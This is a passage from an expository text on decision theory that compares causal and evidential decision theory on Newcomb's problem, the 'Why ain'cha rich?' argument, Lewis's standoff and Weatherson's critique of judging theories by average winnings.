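The last column would change under the evidential theory of MacDermott and colleagues that conditions on the decision rule. Like their version of FDT, it is updateless, so it takes only one box even when both are transparent. They say it seems to differ from FDT only on problems like the smoking lesion, and that philosophers question whether those problems are well defined. A tester who dropped all such problems could not tell the two theories apart.

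### Does the richer agent choose better?

The table shows how the methods differ but not which of them is right. One proposal, which Ahmed and Huw Price defend in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012), is to judge them by results. They argue that CDT recommends two-boxing even though everyone can see in advance that two-boxers earn less on average than one-boxers.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis replies that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million dollars. By the time they chose, the opaque box was empty, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that a good enough predictor can reward irrational behaviour. A character in a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* similarly complains that the argument compares people who had different opportunities.

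The small Newcomb's problem shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In 1,000 games with an 80% accurate predictor, the average winnings are

| Closed box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | $10 (400 people) | $11 (100 people) |
| Empty | $0 (100 people) | $1 (400 people) |
| All games | $8 | $3 |

Two-boxers do better among people whose boxes have the same contents, but one-boxers do better overall. Causal decision theorists think the rows for full and empty boxes give the fair comparison, because the agent can't change which of those rows it is in. Evidentialists use the bottom row, because the agent doesn't know which of the other rows it is in and its choice is evidence about that. Both sides accept all the figures, so the figures can't settle which comparison is right.

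#### Lewis's standoff

Lewis asked whether two-boxers could at least persuade one-boxers that a predictor can reward irrationality, whichever theory of rationality is correct. He tried to construct a case in which the predictor rewards choices that are irrational *by EDT's standards*. The predictor announces that it will leave the million only if it expects the agent to make the choice EDT forbids.

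Newcomb's problem cannot be set up so that the predictor leaves the million for whichever choice EDT forbids. If EDT forbids one-boxing or two-boxing, the predictor leaves the million for agents who make that choice, so EDT recommends it. If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never leaves the million, so taking both boxes is a thousand dollars better and EDT is not indifferent.

An evidentialist can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could reward irrationality in a way the agent foresees. Lewis, a two-boxer, concluded that the argument was a standoff. Some people suggested to him that an agent certain to act rationally would assign probability zero to one-boxing, which would avoid the first contradiction. He replied that an agent this certain is no longer deliberating.

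#### Winning as a standard

Everitt and colleagues hold that getting the most utility is what matters, even if it requires "crazy decisions". They conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer, since EDT loses in the toxoplasmosis problem and CDT loses in Newcomb's problem.

But average results don't support both of these verdicts. People who pet the kitten end up with −7 on average, compared with −2 for people who don't, so petting loses by the standard that favours one-boxers. Everitt and colleagues say petting wins because it adds 1 to an agent's utility whether or not the agent is infected. Causal decision theorists defend two-boxing in the same way. Neal imagines a non-smoker asking a smoker with the lesion, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that the lesion is to blame and that the non-smoker gave up a pleasure for nothing.

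The appeal to results can also count against EDT. MacDermott and colleagues point out that in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent takes both boxes and does worse on average than an agent that could bind itself to take only one on seeing the million.

In the game where a demon guesses how a coin landed, always saying "Up" earned 127 on average and the evidentialist's strategy earned 42. Weatherson replaces the game's largest prize, 400, with x. Always saying "Up" then earns (108 + x)/4, which is more than the evidentialist's strategy earns if x is above 60 and less if x is below 60. But an agent can win this prize only when the coin lands heads, and both kinds of agent say "Up" after heads for any positive x. They disagree only after tails, when the prize is already out of reach. Changing x can therefore change which theory's followers end up richer, even though x is not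 relevant to either theory in the case where they disagree. Weatherson concludes that average winnings are a guide to which theory an agent would have done best to adopt at the start, but that evidentialists cannot consistently use them to decide which later choice is rational.
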